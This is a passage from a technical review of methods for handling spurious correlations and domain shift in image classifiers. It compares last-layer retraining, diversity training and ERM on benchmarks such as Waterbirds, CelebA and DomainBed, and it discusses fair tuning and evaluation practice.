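Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, extended the argument to data from entirely new sources. They used DomainBed, a benchmark suite with several training domains and an unseen test domain. They fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 by ERM on the training domains, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier on its features using labelled examples from every domain, including the test domain. They call this "cheating" because the benchmark normally forbids training on test-domain labels.

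The linear classifier scored roughly 10 to 15 points above the best existing methods, which had no target data. More importantly, it usually came close to a whole network trained with the same access to the test domain, though the gap was about five points on a few domains. Pre-trained features alone did worse, so in this case ERM on the source domains had added something useful.

Rosenfeld and colleagues infer that a small amount of target data would be enough to retrain the last layer, but their experiment only tested retraining with plenty of labels. DomainBed also has several training domains, which makes it less likely that a spurious feature correlates perfectly with the label across all the training data.

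### A cue that ERM learns and one that it barely learns

Pace and colleagues' two-colour task shows that some cues can be easier to read from a network's representation than others. The second colour and the digit each match the noisy label 75% of the time, but the network relies mainly on the first colour, which matches it more often. A linear probe on ERM's representation scored 74.9% when only the second colour was informative, but 54.7% when only the digit was. The objection therefore holds for the second colour, which was readable though hardly used, but not for the digit, at least for a probe with a few hundred labels. When only the digit is informative, retraining the last layer on that many labels would leave accuracy close to chance.

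Since these two cues are equally reliable, the gap probably arises because a digit is harder to recognise than a colour.

Reliability can matter too. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a linear network that predicts a number $y$ from a core signal $s$ and a spurious one. In the source data, $y$ equals $s$ plus noise of variance $\eta_c^2$, and the spurious signal equals $y$ plus noise of variance $\eta_s^2$. The best source predictor gives the core signal the weight

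$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}$$

and the spurious signal the weight $1-\alpha$. On the target, the spurious signal is pure noise.

Suppose the representation has a single entry containing this mixture, and $s$ has variance 1. If $\eta_c^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta_s^2 = 0.4$, then $\alpha = 0.8$, and the core signal accounts for $0.64/0.656 \approx 98\%$ of the entry's variance on the target. If the two noise levels are swapped, $\alpha = 0.2$ and the share falls to $0.04/0.104 \approx 38\%$. A new head can only rescale the entry, so it scales the noise along with the signal.

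For wider linear networks, Ye and colleagues prove that when the core cue is the less noisy one, the error after retraining approaches at most $1 + \eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ times the lowest possible error. When the core cue is noisier, the error can stay far above the minimum. They observed the same pattern with pre-trained networks on images that combine two cues. Compared with probing the pre-trained network directly, ERM training improved the later probe when the core cue was less noisy and worsened it when the core cue was noisier. They propose freezing some features learned without labels before training the rest by ERM.

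*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves a more pessimistic result for a two-layer convolutional network. Under the paper's data model, the network quickly learns the spurious feature, while its response to the core feature barely changes from initialisation.

### Complete spurious correlations

When the spurious cue predicts every source label, learning the core cue does much less to reduce ERM's training loss. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation between colour and label on coloured digits with five classes, using a small network without pre-training. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which was 94.5% for a network trained with random colours.

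| Training images with the usual colour for their class | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Training a new last layer recovers most of the lost accuracy even when the correlation is complete. But this doesn't prove that ERM learned the digits, because a network can develop general edge and shape detectors while learning something else.

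A second experiment included a control for this. Each image had a zero or one in its top half and the core cue in its bottom half, which was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. The researchers trained ERM networks on the complete images and control networks on the top halves alone. The control networks had never seen the core cue, yet with a new last layer they scored 92.5% on the other digits and 92.1% on the clothing, but only 61.4% on the vehicles.

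When the correlation was complete, the ERM networks did no better than these controls on clothing and vehicles, so training on the whole images seems to have taught them little about either. They did beat the controls on the second digit, reaching 99%. When 1% of the training images had conflicting halves, the ERM networks beat the controls on all three core cues and came close to networks trained on the core cue alone. A few exceptions can therefore make the core cues much more readable, even when the original head still performs badly.

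On Waterbirds, the bird features probably come from ImageNet pre-training. Kirichenko and colleagues removed every training image of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, then trained a pre-trained network on the rest. Its worst-group accuracy was 31.9%. Retraining only the last layer on group-balanced data (DFR) raised this to 89.9%, slightly above the 88.7% obtained from ImageNet features alone.

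The balanced set for this experiment contained 224 images because it came from the original training data, whose smallest group has 56. The result is higher than the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported for DivDis under a complete correlation, although DivDis outperformed last-layer retraining when they compared the two methods using up to 128 labels. The studies differ in training and tuning, and DFR was also tuned on a validation set with group labels. Still, DivDis's advantage on Waterbirds may disappear once a few hundred suitable labels are available.

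### Features in earlier layers

A probe on the last hidden layer can also underestimate what the network has learned. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted linear classifiers to the other layers of frozen networks and kept the best one. For ResNets with plenty of labelled target data, this improved on the last layer by 16.8 points on coloured digits and 6.3 points on MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with several spurious cues. For vision transformers, the differences ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.3.

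On Waterbirds, the last two layers scored almost the same, at 93.9% and 94.0%. But with at most 3% of the target data, the best earlier layer led by 5.7 points on Waterbirds and by 27 on MultiCelebA. Reading the same cue from an earlier layer can therefore take fewer labels.

Uselis and Oh also trained the classifiers on source data alone and used target data only to choose the layer and settings. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% at the last layer to 82.0% at an earlier one. They found that new examples from the smallest groups were more sharply separated from the training examples at the last layer than at earlier ones, which may explain why classifiers trained on the last layer transfer less well.

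An earlier layer may likewise have kept some of the digit information that Pace and colleagues' probe failed to find. If so, their 54.7% understates what ERM learned, but retraining only the last layer would still not recover that information.

### Where the balanced set comes from

Some earlier work suggested that developers might not need a balanced set, because retraining the last layer on held-out data had improved worst-group accuracy even when that data had the same imbalance as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that the cause was neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. Held-out examples would not collapse, so a last layer retrained on them might be less biased. But collapse did not occur within the usual length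 of training on any of four data sets.

They then varied the smaller groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the larger ones, separately in the training set and the held-out set. Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the retrained network's worst-group accuracy closely tracked that of an ERM network trained on data with the same balance. The improvement comes from the information in the balanced set, which retraining the last layer uses with little compute.

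Methods that seem not to need group labels achieve this balance indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), by Qiu and colleagues, retrains the last layer on held-out source data and weights each example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the ERM network gave to the correct label. With $\gamma = 5$, a cow on sand with $\hat p = 0.10$ counts about 70 times as much as a cow on grass with $\hat p = 0.95$. If the source data contain no cows on sand, AFR has no such examples to upweight, so they have to come from the target data.

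How hard it is to collect a balanced sample depends on the target distribution. If cows are equally common on grass and sand there, a random sample is roughly balanced and needs only the usual labels. If the rare group makes up 1% of the data, as in CelebA, finding 50 examples means checking about 5,000 images and knowing which attribute to check. Exact balance isn't always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

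### Whether retraining removes the shortcut

Higher worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the new head ignores the spurious cue. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on images of ImageNet objects placed on random backgrounds. With an ordinary head on the original features, predictions matched the background instead of the object in 14.8% of cases. DFR reduced this only to 11.2%.

Retraining the last layer also had a limited effect on reliance on texture. On images whose shape and texture suggest different classes, an ImageNet network followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Retraining the last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The original representation evidently contains shape information, but a linear head can't rely on it as heavily as a retrained network does.

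*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined DFR on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones show a coloured patch on the patient's skin. To fill the missing group, the researchers pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets. The balanced set had 60 images per group.

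| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

DFR raised accuracy on the original worst group by 21 points, but accuracy on benign cases without a patch fell by almost 17 points, making them the new worst group. Much of this change probably has little to do with patches. ERM did equally badly on malignant images with and without a patch, whereas a network that used patches as strong evidence of a benign lesion should have done worse on those with one. Benign images outnumber malignant ones by more than seven to one in the training set, which would bias any classifier towards predicting "benign". A balanced set removes that bias and shifts errors from malignant to benign images.

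The patch still affects the new classifier, since both classes are much easier for it to classify when a patch is present. One possible reason is that pasted patches look different from real ones, so the head could have learned that a pasted patch means "malignant". In that case, the balanced set would have introduced a new shortcut.

Le and colleagues looked for the cause in individual neurons. Heat maps showed some that responded only to the lesion and others that responded to patches or to irrelevant areas such as the image border. DFR set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero and removed many of the irrelevant neurons. But it kept some that responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch when there was one. A linear head can keep or drop such a neuron, but it can't make the neuron respond to the lesion instead of the patch. They warn that heat maps may be inaccurate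 and that findings on one data set may not apply to others.

Larger pre-trained networks reduce these difficulties but do not remove them. *$A^2$* (2026) uses DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pre-trained without labels. It crops each image to the area that a small DINOv2 network attends to, then gives the crop to a much larger one. On three of five benchmarks, this gave higher worst-group or worst-class accuracy than a linear probe on the large network's representation of the full image. Cropping removes background but also enlarges the object, so either could explain the gain. The method of fitting the probe also matters. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening improved DFR on Waterbirds and also helped ordinary probes on a vision transformer pre-trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

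### When a new last layer is enough

Results on the standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, with a pre-trained network, support the objection that ordinary training already learns the features needed. The source data contain some exceptions to the shortcut, the core cue can be read from the network's features, and retraining the last layer on a few hundred balanced examples brings ERM to the level of group DRO. On similar problems, developers who can get such examples should try this before adding a diversity loss.

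The case for diversity training is strongest on images that pair a digit with a car or truck. The two cues are perfectly correlated in the source data, the vehicle (the core cue) is much harder to learn than the digit (the spurious one), and the networks have no pre-training. ERM with a new last layer scores about the same as the control (61.4%), while DivDis exceeded 75% and D-BAT reached 73.3% on their versions of the task. The networks and measures differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But explicitly rewarding disagreement encouraged these networks to learn vehicle features, which fitting the source labels did not require.

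Whether ordinary training learns the needed features depends on a combination of conditions, including pre-training and the training data. A complete correlation did little harm on Waterbirds because ImageNet pre-training had already supplied the bird features. On CelebA, the biased data were enough to learn hair colour, so a lack of pre-training did little harm. When pre-training is missing and data are also scarce, diversity training may not help. In Benoit and colleagues' tests on completely correlated Waterbirds, DivDis and D-BAT scored 25% or less without pre-training.

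## How the methods are compared with empirical risk minimisation

In Benoit and colleagues' tests on completely correlated Waterbirds, DivDis and D-BAT beat ERM by about 40 points. Unlike ERM, both were also trained on unlabelled photographs in which the cues conflict. A fair comparison gives every method the same information, network and tuning effort, so that only the diversity loss differs.

### What each method receives

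The table lists what the main methods used in their own experiments beyond labelled source data.

| Method | Unlabelled target inputs | Target labels | Group or environment labels | Pretrained network | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace and colleagues' penalty | No | For the final classifier and tuning | No | No | Two to five small networks and a critic |
| DivDis | Yes | Usually 16, to pick a head | No | For natural images | About twice ERM's |
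| D-BAT | Yes, or related images | To pick a model | No | For natural images | One network per predictor |
| Gradient penalty | Only in the 2022 version | To pick a model | No | For natural images | Up to 96 small classifiers |
| Project and Probe | No | For the probe and tuning | No | Yes | Very little |
| DFR | No | No | On a held-out set | For natural images | A new last layer |
| JTT | No | No | For tuning | For natural images | Two training runs |
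| Group DRO | No | No | On every training example | For natural images | About the same as ERM's |
| IRM | No | For tuning, in the original experiments | Environments | No | About the same as ERM's |

ACE needs the same target data as DivDis, plus an assumed lower bound on the mix rate.

Any of these inputs can raise accuracy without diversity. Unlabelled target images let a network's normalisation layers adjust to a new camera or hospital, a few target labels can correct the last layer, and averaging several networks cancels some of their individual errors. Each explanation has its own control:

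- Train on the same unlabelled images with the weight of the diversity loss set to zero.
- Give ERM the same target labels, either in its training set or to fit a new last layer.
- Train an ensemble of the same size from different seeds, and select or combine its members in the same way.

Lee and colleagues ran the second and third controls on completely correlated Waterbirds. DivDis performed far better than both, so neither the target labels nor the number of predictors explains the gap. A run with the diversity weight set to zero would also have ruled out the effect of merely processing target images. They also tested the gradient penalty, which scored only 33.4% in the worst group, but they used just two classifiers, while Teney and colleagues had trained dozens.

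When a method trains many networks, picking the best one can by itself produce a large gain. Suppose 20 ERM networks differ only by seed, and their target accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations, or 5.6 points, above the mean. With 100 networks, the advantage is 7.5 points. The best member of a diverse collection should therefore be compared with the best of an equal number of ERM networks. Teney and colleagues made this comparison on the four-image collages, where even the best of 32 ERM networks stayed near chance on three of the four cues.

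### Choosing settings under a shift

Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the weight of a penalty and the moment to stop training. Without a shift, one keeps the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out data. Under a shift, held-out source data may favour the wrong model, and labelled target data may not exist yet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They compare three rules for training data that come from several domains:

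- Training-domain validation holds back part of every source domain and picks the model that does best on it. This assumes that the target resembles the sources.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all but one source domain, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this for each domain. It assumes that the target differs from the sources roughly as they differ from one another.
- Test-domain validation, or "oracle" selection, uses labelled examples from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, and they limit it to one look at the target per combination of settings.

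A method can seem to work under one rule and not under another. These are the results on Colored MNIST, averaged over the three possible test environments.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 57.8% | 67.7% |

Under the first rule, ERM should score roughly 53.3% averaged over the three test environments, close to the measured 51.5%. When the test environment is the one where colour matches the label 10% of the time, ERM relies on colour and is right 10% of the time. When either of the others is held out, colour matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, so the best classifier uses the digit and is right 75% of the time.

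IRM beats empirical risk minimisation by ten points, but only when target labels are used to choose the settings. IRM can learn to read the digit, but in the case that matters, a model that reads the digit scores 75% on source data and one that reads the colour scores 85%, so choosing by source accuracy favours the model that reads the colour. Pace and colleagues also tuned on shifted data, so their results should be compared with the last row of the table.

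### Tuning with and without group labels

Tuning for worst-group accuracy also uses information about the shift, though less obviously, because someone has to label the background of every validation image. The practice is still common. For example, *DDB* (2025), which balances training sets with generated images, tunes for worst-group validation accuracy on every data set.

Lee and colleagues tuned DivDis on ordinary Waterbirds and CelebA, once for worst-group accuracy and once for average accuracy. The table shows the worst-group accuracy in both cases. The figures for the other methods come from Liu and colleagues. CVaR DRO concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, and LfF gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network fits poorly.

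| Data set and tuning | DivDis | JTT | LfF | CVaR DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | 85.6% | 86.7% | 78.0% | 75.9% |
| Waterbirds, tuned for average | 81.0% | 62.5% | 44.1% | 62.0% |
| CelebA, tuned for worst group | 55.0% | 81.1% | 77.2% | 64.4% |
| CelebA, tuned for average | 55.0% | 40.6% | 24.4% | 36.1% |

Without group labels, DivDis loses 4.6 points on Waterbirds, while JTT loses 24.2. This is a practical advantage for DivDis, but its accuracy on CelebA is low. It scores 55.0% there with or without group labels, which is the best result without them but 26 points below JTT's result with them.

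DivDis and empirical risk minimisation also used different data. DivDis trained on unlabelled target images, used target labels to pick a head, and was tuned using the average from labelled target data. Lee and colleagues found that source accuracy rose and fell with worst-group accuracy across their settings, which suggests that source labels might have been enough for tuning. That is less likely when the spurious feature and the label are completely correlated in the source data, the case for which Daniels and colleagues designed their selection rule.

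Group labels may matter less if models are chosen by a better measure than average accuracy. *Change is Hard* (2023) compares 20 algorithms on 12 data sets, with 16 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and more than 10,000 trained models. Choosing models by overall accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points. Choosing them by accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels, lowered it by only 1.8 points on average and 5.0 on CelebA. This rule plausibly works on CelebA because the smallest group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so a model that does badly on the group also does badly on the class. It doesn't help when the correlation is complete, because a grass detector then classifies both classes perfectly.

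JTT's advantage over ERM largely disappeared in this study when no method had group labels. JTT scored 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, compared with 69.1% and 57.6% for ERM. DFR, which retrains the last layer, still scored 89.0% and 73.7%.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to find out how much domain generalisation algorithms gain over ERM under equal conditions. It covers seven image data sets, each with several domains. For every algorithm and every choice of test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits. Testing fourteen algorithms required training 58,000 models. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for every data set except the two based on MNIST.

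The next table gives average accuracy over the seven data sets for ERM and three other algorithms. CORAL, the best overall, matches the mean and covariance of the representations across domains.

| Selection rule | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6% | 67.5% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.7% | 69.2% | 66.9% | 67.9% |

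Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any of the rules. In their own figures, CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. A year earlier, they had reached much the same conclusion with nine algorithms and 45,900 networks.

DomainBed's ERM also matched the best methods published by 2020. It averaged 81.9% accuracy on four data sets, while the best competing result on each averaged 81.6%. Some of those competitors used the smaller ResNet-18. Switching ERM from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised its accuracy by 3.7 points, more than any algorithm in DomainBed gained over ERM. A method tested with a newer network can therefore seem to improve on an older baseline even if the improvement comes entirely from the network.

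Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz restrict their negative finding to the setting they tested. They also note that many of the algorithms reduce to ERM when their penalty weight is zero, so careful tuning should rarely leave them far behind it. None of the fourteen algorithms trains a set of diverse predictors, and DomainBed's rules forbid any adaptation to target data. The results are therefore a reason to avoid weak baselines and uneven tuning, but they provide little evidence about whether diversity helps when a few target labels are available.

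### Equal tuning since DomainBed

Researchers still often copy baseline scores from earlier papers. *SAGE* (2026) reports new runs for its own method and ERM, but copies the other results from the original papers. Copied scores can be misleading even for ERM. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ERM with a ResNet-50 on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places, and measured 49.0%, compared with 46.1% in DomainBed. A rerun of another method, IB-ERM, gave 50.3% instead of the published 56.4%. The reruns reduced IB-ERM's lead over ERM from 10.3 points to 1.3.

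In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They tested ERM against eight specialised methods, gave each the same search over settings, and selected models using data from the training domains. They trained 7,402 networks in total. The table compares ERM with the best specialised method for each task and with a model trained on the target domain.

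| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the improvements over ERM as marginal overall. That fits the second and fourth rows, but gains of five points on kitchen actions and eight on motor faults are substantial. It is hard to know which method to use, however, because MBCD, the best method for kitchen actions, did slightly worse than ERM on motor faults. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results also overstates the gain a developer could expect.

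### Artificial tasks, modified photographs and field data

Colored MNIST and the collages are useful because researchers know the core cue and can calculate the best possible score. If a network classifies correctly when only the digit is informative, it must have learned the digit. But the same knowledge makes it easy to design a solution, such as converting Colored MNIST to greyscale to remove the shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore rule out such prior knowledge on artificial data. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) notes that most of the methods it discusses beat ERM on toy tasks, but not significantly on realistic ones.

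Completely correlated Waterbirds is a harder test because the birds and backgrounds come from real photographs. Researchers still chose the background as the shortcut, and the target data contain many birds on the wrong background. A high score shows that a method can separate two cues in realistic images when the unlabelled data include examples where the cues conflict, but not how often developers will have such data.

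WILDS, the collection that includes Camelyon17, tests whether a method helps with shifts that nobody designed. If accuracy at the new hospital rises, the method is useful there, but we can't tell from the score whether the network stopped using a shortcut or simply adjusted to a different stain. Camelyon17 scores are also noisy. With a standard deviation of seven points, about what Koh and colleagues found, measuring the difference between two methods with a standard error of 1.5 points takes about 44 runs of each. DivDis's 90.4% on Camelyon17 is encouraging, but Lee and colleagues took the scores of all the competing methods from an earlier paper.

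The best method can also differ between benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds, DFR, was second-worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. They found similar differences within WILDS. They propose that on a useful benchmark, ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the ranking of methods should be similar to their ranking on benchmarks of similar difficulty.

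To measure how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation, they train one model by ERM and another with small groups weighted more heavily, then compare the probabilities that the two assign to the correct labels in the worst group:

$$K = \log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

A large $K$ means that reweighting helps a lot, so the correlation caused much of the harm. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. CelebA and Waterbirds meet all three conditions, while MultiNLI fails the last. Bell and colleagues advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of their own data. However, calculating $K$ requires group labels, which developers who turn to diversity methods often lack.

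### Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA in 2026

ERM's original classifier is easy to beat on these two data sets, but ERM with a new last layer is not. The next table gives worst-group accuracies for ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s, compiled by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*. CHORD is their own method. Evidential Alignment had the highest average of the earlier methods that use no group labels and have results on all four of their main benchmarks.

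| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Evidential Alignment | None | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| CHORD | None | 93.1% | 89.1% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |

CHORD retrains ERM's last layer. It freezes the ERM network, uses other pretrained networks to look for images that seem atypical of their class, such as waterbirds on land, and gives those images more weight when it fits the new layer. CHORD matches DFR without group labels, which is a clear advance, but its image version uses extra information from six additional pretrained networks. Without any additional views of the data, CHORD scores 84.3% on CelebA.

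CHORD also fits the new layer on the validation images. In Waterbirds, these show each kind of bird equally often on land and water, so fitting on them with only class labels already provides much of the balance that Hill and colleagues found decisive. CelebA's validation set is about as unbalanced as its training set, so the 42-point gain over ERM on CelebA is stronger evidence than the Waterbirds result.

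Papers can even disagree about whether a method uses group labels. Li and colleagues list the method CnC, which scored 88.8% on CelebA, as using none, but *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists it among the methods that use group labels for validation.

More elaborate methods have gained little over DFR on Waterbirds. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, cut out each bird with a segmentation model, generate four new backgrounds for it, and train a ResNet-50 to represent the same bird similarly on all of them. They then apply group DRO, using group labels for every training image. Their worst-group accuracy is 92.5% (standard deviation 0.3 points), compared with 92.3% (0.4 points) for DFR in the same table. The gain over DFR was larger on MetaShift, which also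 tests reliance on context, with 81.7% against 72.8%.

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train a second classifier to recognise the spurious cue, and penalise the main classifier for relying on the same parts of the image. This requires labels for the cue. On their version of Waterbirds, which has different group proportions, the method reached 87.5%, group DRO 86.0% and ERM 23.7%. ERM did much better on the hard version of Spawrious, a set of artificial images of dogs on changing backgrounds, scoring 54.9% in the worst group. Four methods that use environment labels did not clearly beat ERM there: IRM scored 35.2%, CORAL 53.7%, MMD 54.4% and DANN 55.4%.

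Medina and colleagues' method reached 66.3% on the same task, but its results varied by 8.7 points and DANN's by 9.3, so the size of its lead over DANN is uncertain.

ERM's scores depend heavily on the set-up, with 72.6% on one version of a data set and 23.7% on another. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), ERM's worst-group accuracy ranges from 20% to 84% across settings. That paper refits only the last layer and tests on a different pool of images, and it states that its scores are not comparable with published ones. Its main analysis excludes 33 of 200 runs for low worst-group accuracy, but an appendix includes them.

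The three 2026 comparisons by Li, Yadav, Medina and their colleagues all omit DivDis and D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues ran the most recent direct test of them on ordinary Waterbirds, where DivDis scored 67.7% and ERM 51.1%. That 67.7% can't be compared with CHORD's 93.1%, because the two studies' ERM baselines differ by more than 21 points.

### Whether pretraining has made the benchmarks easy

On PACS, whose domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, DomainBed's ERM scored 85.5% with a ResNet-50. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 95.0% for a linear ERM classifier on features from CLIP, a network trained to match images from the web with their captions. That paper's own method adds 1.8 points, and its gains tend to shrink as the networks get larger.

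Such scores may not reflect an ability to handle new domains. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP on 57 million natural images, without drawings and other renditions. This model did much worse on renditions than the usual CLIP, which had evidently seen similar images during training. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) calls for harder tests for the same reason.

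ImageNet pretraining raises a similar concern. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, compared a linear probe on a pretrained ResNet-50 with fine-tuning the whole network. On Office-Home, the probe scored higher (67.9% against 65.5%), so most of the useful features came from ImageNet. With MoCo-v2, which pretrains without labels, fine-tuning scored higher (57.3% against 43.4%). Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels, or not at all, and testing each trained model on several target domains.

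In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) separated images that CLIP already matched well with their labels from those it matched poorly. The table shows accuracy on two of their five data sets and the averages over all five. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the network close to its pretrained state.

| Model | PACS | Terra Incognita | Average | Average, poorly matched images |
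|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 97.0% | 33.2% | 71.5% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 85.2% | 39.0% | 65.5% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 96.8% | 58.5% | 78.1% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the target as well | 97.2% | 92.4% | 86.8% | 75.8% |

CLIPood beats ERM by 12.6 points on average, far more than any method gained in DomainBed. But fine-tuning CLIP with ERM made it worse than not training it on the source data at all, so part of CLIPood's lead comes from preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining. Teterwak and colleagues also used each method's recommended settings instead of tuning all the methods equally. CLIPood's ten-point lead on poorly matched images suggests that it does more than preserve performance on easy cases, although it still falls far short of the model trained on the target data.

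Terra Incognita is still hard, and so is CelebA for plain ERM. In Li and colleagues' tests, replacing the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 79.0%, but lowered it on CelebA from 47.2% to 39.7%. CHORD reached 87.4% on CelebA with the same transformer, so the representation contained information about hair colour that ERM's last layer did not use.
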